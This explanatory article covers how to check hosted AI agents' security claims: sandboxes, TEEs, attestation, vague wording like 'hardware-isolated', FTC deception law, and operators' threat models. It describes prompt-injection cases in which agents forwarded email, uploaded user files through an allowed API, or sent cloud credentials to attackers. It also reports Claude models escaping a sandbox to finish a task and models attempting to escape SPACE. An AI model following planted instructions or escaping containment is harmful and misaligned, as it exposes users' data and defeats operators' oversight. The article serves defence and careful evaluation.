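# Checking the security claims of hosted AI agents: isolation, remote attestation, reproducible builds and published threat models

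## Hosted AI agents and the parties that must be trusted

A hosted AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks for customers on machines that a company owns or rents. It can run programs, browse the web and use accounts the customer has connected, such as email. The service is called an agent platform, and the company that runs it is the operator. Each customer is called a tenant because many customers' work shares the same machines. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents and Perplexity's Computer are examples. OpenAI's ChatGPT works similarly when it uses connected "apps".

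Operators commonly tell customers that each task runs in isolation, that no customer can reach another's data and that the data is safe. Customers can rarely inspect the system to check this, because the software is closed and the machines are in someone else's data centre. Calling the data "safe" also leaves unclear who it is safe from. Checking such a claim requires knowing which parts of the platform handle the data and who controls each part.

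### One task, from request to report

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the month's invoices in an email account, summarise them and file a report in a shared folder. Operators divide this work differently, but their published descriptions have enough in common to trace the task from start to finish.

The request first reaches the control plane, the operator's software that creates, schedules, connects and deletes the environments in which agents run code. Perplexity launched its sandbox platform, SPACE, in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026). SPACE's control plane receives all requests through a single interface and determines when to create and destroy each environment, according to *Perplexity Unveils SPACE, a Secure Sandbox Platform for AI Agents*.

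The agent loop, a program also called the harness, then sends the conversation to the model and acts on the reply. The model runs on a model server and returns text, in this case a request to search the mailbox for invoices. The loop carries out the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, repeating until the report is done. The model server may belong to a company other than the operator. For example, SiliconANGLE reports that Perplexity Computer uses over 19 models, including Claude, Gemini and Grok.

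To search the mailbox, the agent needs a connector, which is an adapter to an outside service. The connector needs a credential, usually an OAuth token, which is a revocable pass that the mail provider issues once the user consents, so the user never hands over a password. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company moved these tokens into a separate credential store. Its first design put the loop, the credentials and the code the model wrote in one container, an isolated group of processes on a Linux machine. An attacker who could influence the model only had to persuade it to read its own environment to get the tokens. In the later design, a proxy receives the connector call, fetches the matching token from the store and contacts the outside service, so the loop never handles the token. According to its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), OpenAI also keeps credentials out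 of the model's input, and it gives the model only the retrieved passages of a file.

Some of the invoices are PDFs, so the model writes a short program to extract the amounts and add them up. That program runs in the sandbox, a restricted environment for unreviewed code. Each session on Anthropic's platform gets a fresh Linux container, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*. SPACE uses a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

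If the program needs an exchange rate from the web, its request leaves through an egress proxy, which checks the destination against a list of permitted hosts. Anthropic can also insert secrets at this point, as its *Authenticate with vaults* describes. The sandbox holds a meaningless placeholder, which Anthropic replaces with the real key as the request leaves. Only outgoing requests are changed, so if the program trades the key for a temporary session token, that token arrives in the sandbox in readable form.

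The agent then files the report through a second connector, and a record of the work remains. The *Claude Managed Agents overview* says the service does not qualify for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no customer content, because Anthropic stores conversation history, sandbox state and outputs on its servers. Customers can delete sessions themselves. OpenAI's exportable logs of app activity include both the query and the items returned. A promise to destroy the sandbox after each task, such as Perplexity makes, therefore covers only one copy of the invoices, and separate promises are needed for logs and stored sessions.

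| Component | Data from the invoice task that it handles in readable form | What someone in control of it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Control plane | Customer's identity, settings, list of connected accounts | Start altered software, or attach one customer's credentials to another's session |
| Agent loop | The request, email text, tool results, draft report | Change what the model receives or which tools run |
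| Model server | The same text, at every turn | Copy the text or return false answers |
| Connector and its proxy | Searches, returned emails, the token during a call | Read or send mail within the token's permissions |
| Credential store | Tokens, but no emails | Open the mailbox without using the agent |
| Sandbox | Attachments, the model's program, the report file | Falsify totals, or try to break out |
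| Egress proxy | Destinations, and whole requests where it inserts secrets | Copy secrets or let data out |
| Storage | Session history, files, logs | Read or alter the record long after the task |

### Who could read or alter the invoices

Isolation claims usually concern protection from other tenants. If two customers' sandboxes share a machine, code in one may get through the isolation boundary, the mechanism that separates it from the host and from other sandboxes. A mistake in shared software can also expose data without a break-out. OpenAI describes its customers' search indexes as "logically isolated", which normally means that software rules keep them apart on shared infrastructure. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that before the launch of claude.ai, the company's engineers concentrated their review on the newer parts they had built themselves, because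 the established isolation software they built around had already withstood years of attack.

An outside attacker can get at the invoices without attacking the platform, by sending an email that the agent will read. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) describes a case very close to the invoice task, in which hidden instructions in a stranger's message direct an email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it works because language models cannot reliably distinguish trusted instructions from text they were only meant to read. The paper also repeats a warning about agents that, like the invoice agent, combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside.

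The operator's staff, by contrast, may have legitimate access. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Perplexity and Purdue University, counts developers and operators among the relevant adversaries. It includes both misuse of privileged access and honest mistakes such as bugs and misconfigurations. Staff may need access to user data for ordinary work such as debugging. In Anthropic's first design, an engineer who wanted to know why a session was stuck would have had to open a command line inside a container that often held user data. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account gets the same access.

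Operators often rely on a cloud provider. OpenAI, for instance, keeps retrieved content and indexes in Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a research system designed on the assumption that the cloud provider is hostile. The assumed attacker controls the host's operating system, network and storage, and can therefore read or change unprotected memory and replay or forge messages.

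Trust in the chip maker matters most when the processor itself has to keep out the operator and the cloud provider. Omega relies on AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. If either has a flaw that defeats this protection, a hostile cloud provider becomes a threat again.

Li and colleagues add component suppliers, network attackers and people with access to the user's own device. The mail provider also has the invoices, regardless of what the agent does. OpenAI advises customers who add a custom connector run by a third party to treat anything sent to it as shared outside the company.

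### Kernels, virtual machines and cryptographic tools

A kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs use it to reach memory, disks and the network. Ordinary containers on one machine share a kernel, so a flaw in it can expose all of them. A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software, with its own kernel. A hypervisor runs beneath the virtual machines and uses processor features to keep them apart. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine running on it.

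A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change to the file gives a different one. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find two different files with the same hash. Two people can therefore compare hashes to confirm that they have the same file, but a match doesn't show whether the file is harmless.

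A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check that this private key signed exactly this message. The check still succeeds if the message is untrue or if a thief signed it with a stolen private key.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that keeps a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including its administrator. It encrypts data on the way into memory and decrypts it only for computation, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains. RAND also relays a vendor's sales claim that such hardware is tamper-proof against physical access, but Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks from what Omega defends against. A virtual machine that runs wholly inside a TEE is a confidential VM.

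A measurement is a hash of the software loaded into a TEE. In remote attestation, the hardware signs the measurement and sends it to a distant customer, who compares it with the value expected for that software. RAND uses "attestation" more loosely, to include assurances about a model's fairness or performance.

### Where each defence stops

A microVM makes it hard for another tenant's code to reach the invoices. It does not stop someone who sends a malicious email, because the agent reads and forwards the messages through its own mail connector with a valid token, so the attack doesn't require breaking out of the sandbox. It also does not stop an administrator who controls the hypervisor.

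Keeping tokens out of the sandbox stops code there from stealing them, but an agent influenced by an attacker can still ask the connector to use them. Similarly, a list of permitted destinations doesn't stop an agent from sending data to an attacker through a destination on the list. Anthropic describes a case from Claude Cowork, which runs in a virtual machine on the user's computer. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account through Anthropic's API, which the list allowed because the product needs it. The company has since added a proxy that rejects any key except the session's own. The failure did not depend on where the virtual machine ran, so a hosted agent with a permitted upload service could have the same weakness.

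Asking the user to approve each action may catch a planted instruction if the user reads the prompt. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93% of permission prompts. Approval prompts do not limit what an administrator can read.

A TEE can keep the invoices from the cloud provider and from staff with access to the host, but a model inside one processes the malicious email just as it would outside. Bodea and colleagues therefore added a separate layer to Omega that checks every tool call against a policy. They also list Omega's trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. It includes the chips and Omega's own runtime.

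Customers can also run the sandbox themselves, which keeps code execution and files on their own machines, but the operator still runs the agent loop and the model. Anthropic still receives tool inputs and outputs in the setup described in its *Self-hosted sandboxes*, and prompts, responses and tool results in the one described in its *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*. If the model has to read an invoice to summarise it, the operator receives the invoice's text.

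### Four grounds for believing a claim

Customers must take the operator's word for most of what they know about these systems. Anthropic, for example, tells users of its connectors that human access to its token vault is tightly restricted and audit-logged. The statement is specific, and a false one could seriously harm the company, but outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's logs to check it. Press coverage does not provide independent confirmation. The published accounts of SPACE largely repeat Perplexity's own description, so two articles that agree are still relying on the same source.

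Third-party assurance comes from someone with access that the customer lacks. OpenAI and Anthropic both cite a SOC 2 Type II report and ISO 27001 certification. In a SOC 2 Type II report, an independent auditor assesses whether a company's controls worked over a period. ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security. The customer must then trust that the auditor was competent and independent, and that the audit covered the component in question.

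A customer can test some claims. Anthropic documents that when the sandbox on its platform makes a web request to a host outside the permitted list, the request fails with a 403 error that names the host. A customer can permit one host, have the agent try another and look for the error. A refusal is good evidence that the route was blocked that day, but this test would not have revealed the Cowork problem, where the destination was on the list. For self-hosted sandboxes, Anthropic suggests having the agent write the machine's kernel details to a file, then checking whether they match the customer's own machine. A match shows that the command ran there, but not what else was sent to Anthropic.

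The remaining ground for trust is a cryptographic proof with stated assumptions. In Omega, a user can request a signed report that ties together the measurements of the platform, the agent's code and the model. If the signature is valid and the measurements match the expected values, the user has evidence of which software is running without relying on the cloud provider's honesty. Bodea and colleagues assume that the hardware functions correctly, the standard cryptography is secure, and nobody uses physical or side-channel attacks (a side channel leaks secrets indirectly, for instance through timing). They also assume that a component, once checked, keeps behaving as its measurement implies. Somebody still has to establish that the identified software treats the invoices properly.

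A customer's grounds for trusting a security claim depend largely on the adversary. A customer can imitate an outside attacker by sending the agent a malicious invoice, and can imitate a hostile tenant, to a limited extent and within the operator's rules, by probing the sandbox from inside. Staff access is much harder to test, because an administrator can copy a sandbox's memory from the host without leaving a trace that the customer could find. Here the customer must rely on the operator's word, perhaps an auditor's, or a proof that depends on the chip.

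## Turning "hardware-isolated" and "secure by default" into claims that can be checked

On 13 May 2026 Perplexity published three sentences on X about the security of Computer. According to the copy in traeai's *Computer is secure by default* (2026), the company wrote that Computer is "secure by default", that each task gets its own "hardware-isolated sandbox" and that the separation between storage and compute is "VPC-level". It added that agents use "short-lived proxy tokens instead of raw API keys". A customer who wanted to check these claims would not know what to look for, because most of the phrases have several accepted meanings, which describe protection against different people.

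The post also names no attacker. Two months earlier, Li and colleagues at Perplexity had listed insiders and component suppliers among the adversaries. They also wrote that absolute security is unattainable and that no single defence is enough.

### Three meanings of "hardware-isolated"

Most engineers would probably take "hardware-isolated" to mean that the sandbox is a virtual machine with its own kernel, separated from its neighbours by processor features. This protects against hostile code, whether the agent or another tenant wrote it. E2B rents out sandboxes, and its sales page *Run agents your security team can sign off on* describes the remaining risk. An attacker who exploits the kernel inside the sandbox "still needs a Firecracker escape to reach the host". Firecracker is Amazon's open-source software for running microVMs.

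A virtual machine does not protect its workload from whoever runs the host, and some sandbox makers say so. PipeOps' *Security & Trust* describes the goal as protecting the host, and by extension other tenants, from malicious workloads. Capsem's *Security Model* treats the host as trusted and excludes attacks by compromised host processes.

"Hardware-isolated" could also mean that a customer's workload has a physical machine to itself, which cloud providers sell as a dedicated host. No other tenants share the machine, so none can reach the customer's data through a hypervisor flaw or a side channel in a shared processor cache. The operator still administers the machine and can read what is on it.

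Only the strictest form of hardware isolation, a TEE with encrypted memory, also keeps out the operator. The customer would still need remote attestation to know that the TEE exists and what runs in it. The TEE protects only what is inside it, so if the agent loop runs on an ordinary server, staff with access to that server can read the conversation.

Two vendors could therefore both advertise hardware isolation while one keeps its own administrators out and the other does not.

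### "Secure by default": which settings, for whom, compared with what

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partner agencies give "secure by default" a usable meaning in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), a guide for software makers. They call a product secure by default if it resists the most common attacks as delivered, without extra steps or charges for the customer. They also want makers to explain the risk to customers who loosen a safe setting.

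Under that definition a claim has to identify the settings, and a single product can have more than one default. BoxLite, a sandbox product for developers, applies its full set of process restrictions if a developer using its Rust runtime passes no security options, but it applies none of them if a developer using Python creates an options object and leaves it empty. Docker warns that the domains its sandboxes may contact by default include broad wildcards, one of which covers many Google services besides AI. It also gives users a command that lists the active rules, so they can see what the default permits.

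The vendor also has to state which users the claim covers. An outside guide, *Perplexity Computer*, reports that Computer went first to individual subscribers at $200 a month and then to enterprise customers at $325. Enterprise administrators have a useful control that restricts which connectors their users see. Individual subscribers don't have this control, and enterprises benefit from it only once someone configures it.

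In February 2026 Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, contrasted Computer with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that typically runs on the user's own machine with broad access to files and passwords, and compared that approach to malware (Fortune, 2026). A remote sandbox keeps an agent's mistakes away from the files on a laptop, but the comparison doesn't help a customer choose between Computer and another hosted agent, or decide whether to connect a mailbox.

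Hidden instructions in emails and web pages are among the most common threats to agents, so "secure by default" ought to cover them. *Perplexity Computer Agent Security Risks*, a rating by the security vendor Adversa AI, finds that Computer's default configuration combines untrusted content, private records and ways to send data out. *Perplexity Computer*, drawing on an outsider's teardown of the product, reports that as a safeguard, Computer asks the user before it sends an email, makes a purchase or deletes a file.

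Before launching its Comet browser, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the browser's AI features. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that the testers used four prompt injection techniques to extract private information from Gmail through the AI assistant. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented this, because the assistant had legitimate access to the mailbox. Comet is a different product, and Perplexity has published its response to the findings.

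The May post is therefore best read as claiming only that every user gets a separate sandbox for each task without having to change a setting.

### "VPC-level" separation

A virtual private cloud (VPC) is a private network that a cloud provider creates in software within its shared network. The provider's customer, here Perplexity, decides which machines in the VPC can reach which others.

Perplexity may have meant that stored files and the machines that run sandboxes are in two separate VPCs with a controlled connection between them. It may instead have meant one VPC with rules for traffic between its parts, or a separate VPC for each customer. The wording fits the two-VPC arrangement best, but only a VPC per customer would separate customers at the network level.

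Separating storage from compute helps against an attacker who has broken out of a sandbox and is searching the network for databases. But a task has to read and write files, so some path to storage must exist, and an attacker who takes over a machine allowed to use that path can use it too. Perplexity's cloud administrators can also change the rules that enforce the separation. Perplexity could make the claim checkable by stating which machines are allowed to connect to a customer's files and whose credentials they use.

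The sentence about tokens is the clearest of the three. It implies that a thief who copies a token from the sandbox gets a credential that soon expires, instead of a lasting key. Perplexity did not say whether "short-lived" means minutes or days, or what a token permits before it expires.

### What the SPACE disclosures settled

SiliconANGLE reported that when Perplexity launched SPACE on 15 July 2026, the company said every Computer task runs in a Firecracker microVM. So from that date, "hardware-isolated" means processor virtualisation with a separate kernel.

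The performance figures fit this, since nobody supplies a fresh physical machine for each task at the pace they show. Perplexity counted more than 1.25 million new sandboxes in a week, about two every second. In production, half of them are ready within 60 milliseconds, according to Le Fil IA's *Perplexity publie en open source SPACE, un bac à sable* (2026), an article that the French site's AI agents wrote and published without a human reading it first.

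Another feature suggests that SPACE is not a TEE. SPACE can save a sandbox's live memory as often as every minute, so that a user can leave a task and resume it days later. To save an ordinary microVM's memory, the host's software copies it, which requires access that a TEE is designed to deny. The published descriptions of SPACE mention no encryption that would keep the host out. Unless Perplexity documents such encryption, customers should assume that its administrators can read a running sandbox.

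Perplexity also said that the sandbox stores no passwords or keys. SiliconANGLE adds that these stay entirely under the user's control, in the user's own password and key management systems. SiliconANGLE's account is hard to reconcile with *Perplexity Computer*, which describes the product before SPACE. It reports that Perplexity manages sign-in for more than 400 connectors on its own servers, with a proxy adding credentials to outgoing requests. If those connectors still work this way, Perplexity holds the credentials outside the sandbox.

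Customers can encrypt stored data with their own keys. Encryption protects the data if someone steals the storage, and revoking the key stops new sandboxes from reading it. SiliconANGLE says revocation makes the data "completely secure", which greatly overstates the protection. Perplexity's systems need the data in readable form while a task is running, and revoking the key afterwards cannot retrieve text that the agent has already sent to a model company. This protection is also not a default, because customers have to supply the key themselves.

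The July account also suggests that a sandbox can outlast its task, since SPACE can keep saved state for up to a week. According to Le Fil IA, the version that Perplexity later released suspends a sandbox by default after six idle hours and saves its memory and files. Saved memory can include material that the agent never wrote to a file, such as the decrypted contents of a document.

More evidence arrived in October. Albergotti (2026), in *Perplexity to give away its AI security software*, reported that SPACE had become open source. Outsiders can now read the code, though running it requires a host with KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Goodtech's *Agents IA en roue libre* reports that nine leading AI models made 118 attempts to escape from SPACE and that none reached the host. This result supports only the claim that those models did not escape in those attempts, although the headline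 calls the sandbox "inviolable".

### What was running in May

None of this shows what Computer was running on when Perplexity made its claim. The company said in mid-July that it had used SPACE internally for two months, so that use began within days of the 13 May post, either before or after. According to a company statement in *What Is Perplexity SPACE?* (Karo, 2026), all Computer sessions ran on SPACE by 16 July. Le Fil IA compares SPACE's speed with that of the "previous provider", so Computer had probably used another company's sandboxes before SPACE.

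Descriptions of the earlier system differ. *Perplexity Computer* reports a dedicated Firecracker microVM for each session and cites a Perplexity blog post about its Sandbox API, a developer service built on the same infrastructure. NeuronFeed's summary of the API's launch describes an "isolated Kubernetes pod". A pod is the basic unit of Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. An ordinary pod shares the host's kernel, so it would not be hardware-isolated in any of the three senses. But PipeOps' software runs pods inside microVMs, so both descriptions may be correct.

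Indirect evidence also suggests that E2B provided Computer's sandboxes, but does not prove it. E2B has written that Perplexity chose its Firecracker-based sandboxes for an earlier data analysis feature. *Perplexity Computer* calls the program that manages each sandbox `envd`, which is also the name of the equivalent program in E2B's open-source software.

The May claim was therefore probably true if it meant isolation by virtual machines. But if an outside provider ran the sandboxes, customers were also trusting a company that the post did not mention.

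### A form for a checkable claim

Readers can check a security claim if it states the asset, the adversary, the mechanism, the scope, the exceptions, the evidence and the date. The table lists these items twice, first using only the May post and then using what was public by the end of October.

| Part of the claim | Question it answers | May post | With the later disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | What is protected? | Not stated, apart from API keys | A task's files and memory, and stored credentials |
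| Adversary | Against whom? | Not stated | Hostile code in a sandbox, including another tenant's |
| Mechanism | What would the attacker have to defeat? | "Hardware-isolated", "VPC-level", proxy tokens | A Firecracker microVM with its own kernel, with credentials held outside it |
| Scope | Which product, users and components? | Every Computer task | The sandboxes of all Computer sessions, but not the model servers |
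| Exceptions | What is not protected? | None given | Access by administrators, planted instructions, data sent to model companies |
| Evidence | Why believe it? | None given | Company statements, published code, 118 failed escape attempts |
| Date | When was it true? | 13 May 2026, system not named | From 15 July 2026 |

The exceptions in the last column follow from how microVMs and agents work. Perplexity did not list them, and it could narrow them by documenting further protections.

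A claim that an agent is "secure" may not refer to the customer's files, though customers will read it that way. Albergotti describes SPACE as software for combating rogue AI agents, and PipeOps' first aim is to protect the host. In these descriptions, the customer's own agent is the adversary and the operator's machines are the asset. A good sandbox helps protect both the machines and the files, but evidence that an agent cannot attack the host does not show that the customer's files are safe from everyone else.

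Using the form, the May statement could become:

> Since 15 July 2026, Computer has run the code for each task in a separate Firecracker microVM with its own kernel. Code in one sandbox cannot read another customer's sandbox unless it defeats Firecracker, the host's kernel or the processor. This isolation covers only the sandbox. It does not keep data from Perplexity's administrators or the companies whose models it uses, or stop an agent from following instructions hidden in a document. Saved copies of a sandbox may last up to a week. The sandbox's source code is public.

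This version leaves out "VPC-level", because nothing Perplexity disclosed gives the phrase a definite meaning. It also leaves out "secure". The remaining claims could be proved wrong, for instance if a researcher found two customers' tasks sharing a kernel, or if a customer resumed a task from a copy that was supposed to have expired.

### When vague wording has legal consequences

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and concerns a point that matters to their decision.

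The FTC generally leaves obvious exaggeration alone, because reasonable people do not take it literally. But if a statement conveys several meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Ambiguous technical terms are therefore riskier than empty praise, because a term like "hardware-isolated" conveys a fact about the system, while "secure" on its own may pass as praise. If a company addresses a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the words, and an engineer and a consumer may understand "hardware-isolated" quite differently.

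The best-known example is Zoom, the video meeting company. It advertised "end-to-end" encryption, which specialists understand to mean that only the participants hold the keys, but Zoom held keys that could have given it access to meetings. In April 2020 the company acknowledged that its use of the term differed from the commonly accepted definition. That November the FTC alleged that Zoom had misled users since at least 2016. The FTC also alleged that the encryption was weaker than advertised, and that some recordings Zoom had promised to encrypt straight after a meeting stayed unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days.

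Zoom settled, and the final order, from 2021, bars it from misrepresenting its security and requires a security programme that an independent assessor reviews every two years. The order included no fine, and two of the five commissioners dissented because they thought the settlement was too weak.

The Zoom case was easier than a case about "hardware-isolated" would be, because "end-to-end" had a settled meaning that the facts contradicted. A virtual machine fits a common engineering meaning of "hardware-isolated", and nothing public shows that Perplexity's statement was false.

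The FTC is now using the same law to question AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, October 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A subpoena is a request for information and does not mean that a company broke the law.

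The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. Keeping a dated record of the evidence behind each security claim makes that basis much easier to show.

### The case for short wording

A company has good reasons to leave some of the seven parts out of a social media post. Few people would read them all, and a long list of exceptions could scare a user away from a hosted sandbox and towards an agent with unrestricted access to their laptop. The company may also look less safe than a competitor that discloses nothing. Details also go out of date, so a post that named Computer's sandbox provider in May could have been wrong by July.

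Some details would help attackers, such as unpatched software versions, internal network addresses or the rules that trigger an alarm, but the form covers none of these. Naming the mechanism helps attackers much less, because a sound design should stay secure even when they know how it works. Perplexity evidently accepts this, as it has published SPACE's code.

A short claim can still be precise. Cloudflare tells developers that when two users share one of its sandboxes, "each user's code can read the other's work". Most people can understand this, and a developer can test it with two accounts. Perplexity could have written something similar: "Each task's code runs in its own virtual machine, which keeps out other customers' code but not our administrators." This would fit in a post, which could link to the full list of assumptions and exceptions.

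## Reading a published threat model

A threat model covers the whole system, unlike a precise security claim such as the rewritten statement about SPACE, which covers one part of a platform. In a threat model, the operator states what it protects, against whom and how, what it assumes, and what it leaves out. None of the three operator documents compared below has "threat model" in its title, so readers have to piece the threat models together from a blog post, a product announcement with its help pages, and a research paper.

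### The parts of a threat model

The assets are whatever an attacker might want to read, alter or block. In the invoice task, they include the emails, the mailbox token and the finished report. Li and colleagues describe a less obvious harm, in which an agent under malicious influence buys from one vendor although another offers the same quality for less. A threat model that lists only "customer data" would not cover this harm, because no data leaks.

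A threat model should describe what each adversary can do, as well as name them. An "external attacker" could be someone who can send the user an email, or someone who has taken over a tool that the agent calls. Filtering incoming email does not stop an attacker who controls the tool.

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust. The invoices cross one when they leave the mail provider and another when the sandbox returns a file to the agent loop. These boundaries depend on where the agent runs. According to Li and colleagues, running it in the cloud adds a boundary and increases network exposure, while running it on the customer's premises increases the risk from insiders and configuration mistakes.

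Assumptions are conditions that must hold for the defences to work. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers agents for business customers, the data an agent can reach depends on permissions in the connected systems, the access granted to each app, the connectors that administrators enable and the way the agent signs in. The customer controls much of this, so a careless setting can expose data without anyone attacking OpenAI. The word "trusted" often marks an assumption too, because a trusted component in a threat model is one that the defences rely on, whether or not it deserves that trust. For example, OpenAI lists "trusted control-plane services" among the measures it uses to run persistent agents internally.

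Exclusions are attacks the operator does not try to stop, while remaining risks are attacks it tries to stop but might not. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) quotes examples of both from OpenAI's help pages for dots, the always-on agents OpenAI introduced in September 2026. OpenAI's password protections do not cover a password the user pastes into the chat. Its defences against hidden instructions reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it". A customer can avoid the first risk by never pasting passwords into the chat, but can only limit the damage from hidden instructions, for instance by keeping the agent away from a bank account.

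### Exclusions first, then unseen changes

Reading the exclusions first saves time, because they may rule out the protection a customer cares about. Capsem, for example, treats the host as trusted, so a customer who wants protection from the host's operator doesn't need to read further.

Many exclusions are not stated, but the reader can find them by comparing the operator's list of adversaries with everyone who could get at the data: other tenants, outside attackers, the operator's staff, the cloud provider, the chip maker and other suppliers. If the document leaves one of them out, the operator has not promised there to protect against them, though it may still have defences. Searching for a word like "insider" is not enough, because it may not refer to staff. In one passage, the Frontier Model Forum uses "insider threats" for agents that an organisation deploys internally.

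The reader should then ask who could change each component without the customer noticing. The operator's staff can normally change the control plane and the agent loop this way, because they install new versions of both.

How much users can check about a connected tool depends on where it runs. Anthropic points out that users can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, whereas a remote tool can change at any time after they approve it. Logs may not help afterwards, because if a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

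Changes to an agent's memory can also go unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "memory poisoning" for an attack that plants information the agent keeps and acts on in later tasks. Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as telling users that they cannot currently view, delete or directly modify a dot's individual memories. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the dot from sharing memories with ChatGPT but does not erase what the dot already has. A planted instruction could therefore remain without the user seeing it, though the user might notice its effects in OpenAI's activity view, which lists what the dot has done.

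### Three operators' accounts compared

Anthropic's May 2026 account of how it contains Claude comes closest to a threat model for actual products. It divides the risks into misuse by users, including carelessness; misbehaviour by the model, meaning harmful actions that nobody requested; and attacks from outside. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

The defences have three layers. Limits on the environment determine what the agent can reach, training and classifiers influence what the model tends to do, and restrictions on tools reduce the harm outside content can cause. Anthropic expects the model layer to fail sometimes and publishes figures on how often it does. In one test of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts.

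Anthropic also describes risks it missed. Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a folder before it starts work there, but outsiders reported three flaws that let an attacker's code run before the user agreed. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. The model's defences are meant to catch departures from what the user wants, but here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have prevented the theft. It also reports the leak through an approved domain, and complaints from corporate security teams that their software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine.

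These failures mostly concern software on the user's own computer. Of the three products in the account, only claude.ai runs entirely on Anthropic's servers, and there Anthropic also aims to protect tenants from one another. None of the three kinds of risk includes an Anthropic administrator reading a customer's data. Elsewhere, the company says it restricts and logs human access to the token vault.

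OpenAI published *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps that the user connects. The section headings name protections, such as "A protected workspace for each dot" and "A separate check before dots act", but no adversary. The help pages describe an adversary who hides instructions in a web page, email or document. OpenAI requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money.

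Neither the headings nor the help pages that Xcelcor quotes mention OpenAI's own staff, so a reader should check whom the "protected workspace" keeps out. OpenAI also says that when a user approves a login from the password manager 1Password, the password "isn't shown to the AI model". That assurance does not cover an administrator who controls the dot's browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers. The browser stays signed in until the session expires, so such an administrator might not need the password before then.

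Li and colleagues wrote their March 2026 paper as advice to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their list of adversaries includes insiders, but it describes them as developers or operators who "inadvertently" introduce vulnerabilities, even where it mentions misuse of privileged access. That description fits a careless administrator better than one who sets out to read a customer's files. The list also omits hostile tenants, although the paper warns that an agent system could expose data to the wrong user by mistake.

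The paper is about AI agents in general and mentions Perplexity Computer only as an example. Li and colleagues recommend a layer of conventional code that blocks prohibited actions whatever the model produces, but they do not promise that Computer has one.

| | Anthropic, May 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026, with later help pages | Li and colleagues at Perplexity, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork | Dots | Agents in general |
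| Adversaries named | Careless or malicious users, the model itself, outside attackers | People who hide instructions in content the dot reads | Content providers, component suppliers, network attackers, insiders, people with access to the user's device |
| Operator's own staff | Not among the three kinds of risk | Not in the headings or quoted help pages | Yes, mainly as a source of mistakes |
| Other tenants | Yes, for claude.ai | Not in the headings or quoted help pages | Not on the list |
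| Stated exclusion | Connectors outside Anthropic's reviewed directory, which users should treat as untrusted | Passwords pasted into a chat or document | None for a particular product |
| Remaining risk | Measured rates of successful prompt injection | Hidden instructions may still cause unwanted actions | Determined attackers can get past any single defence |

A customer who mainly fears the operator's staff gets little help from any of these statements. Operators can address that fear directly, as Apple does in the threat model for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI models privately.

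### Fifteen kinds of evidence and the weakest-link rule

An operator that names its adversaries still has to show that its defences work against them. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) offers a framework for judging how far test results support a claim that they do. The three Fujitsu researchers published it in June and revised it in November. They use "AI sandbox" to mean an entire controlled experiment on an AI system, not just the restricted environment where an agent's code runs.

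The framework has fifteen dimensions, each a kind of evidence that a claim might need:

- **Core properties of the experiment:** realism of the surroundings and sensors, control over scenarios, observability, containment and reproducibility.
- **Realism and integration:** portability of scenarios, timing, network realism, physical realism, use of production hardware and software, transfer from test to real use, and injection of attacks and faults.
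- **Scale and accountability:** scalability, openness and governance records.

Robots, vehicles and industrial plants were the main concern, so several dimensions, such as physical realism, do not matter for an email agent.

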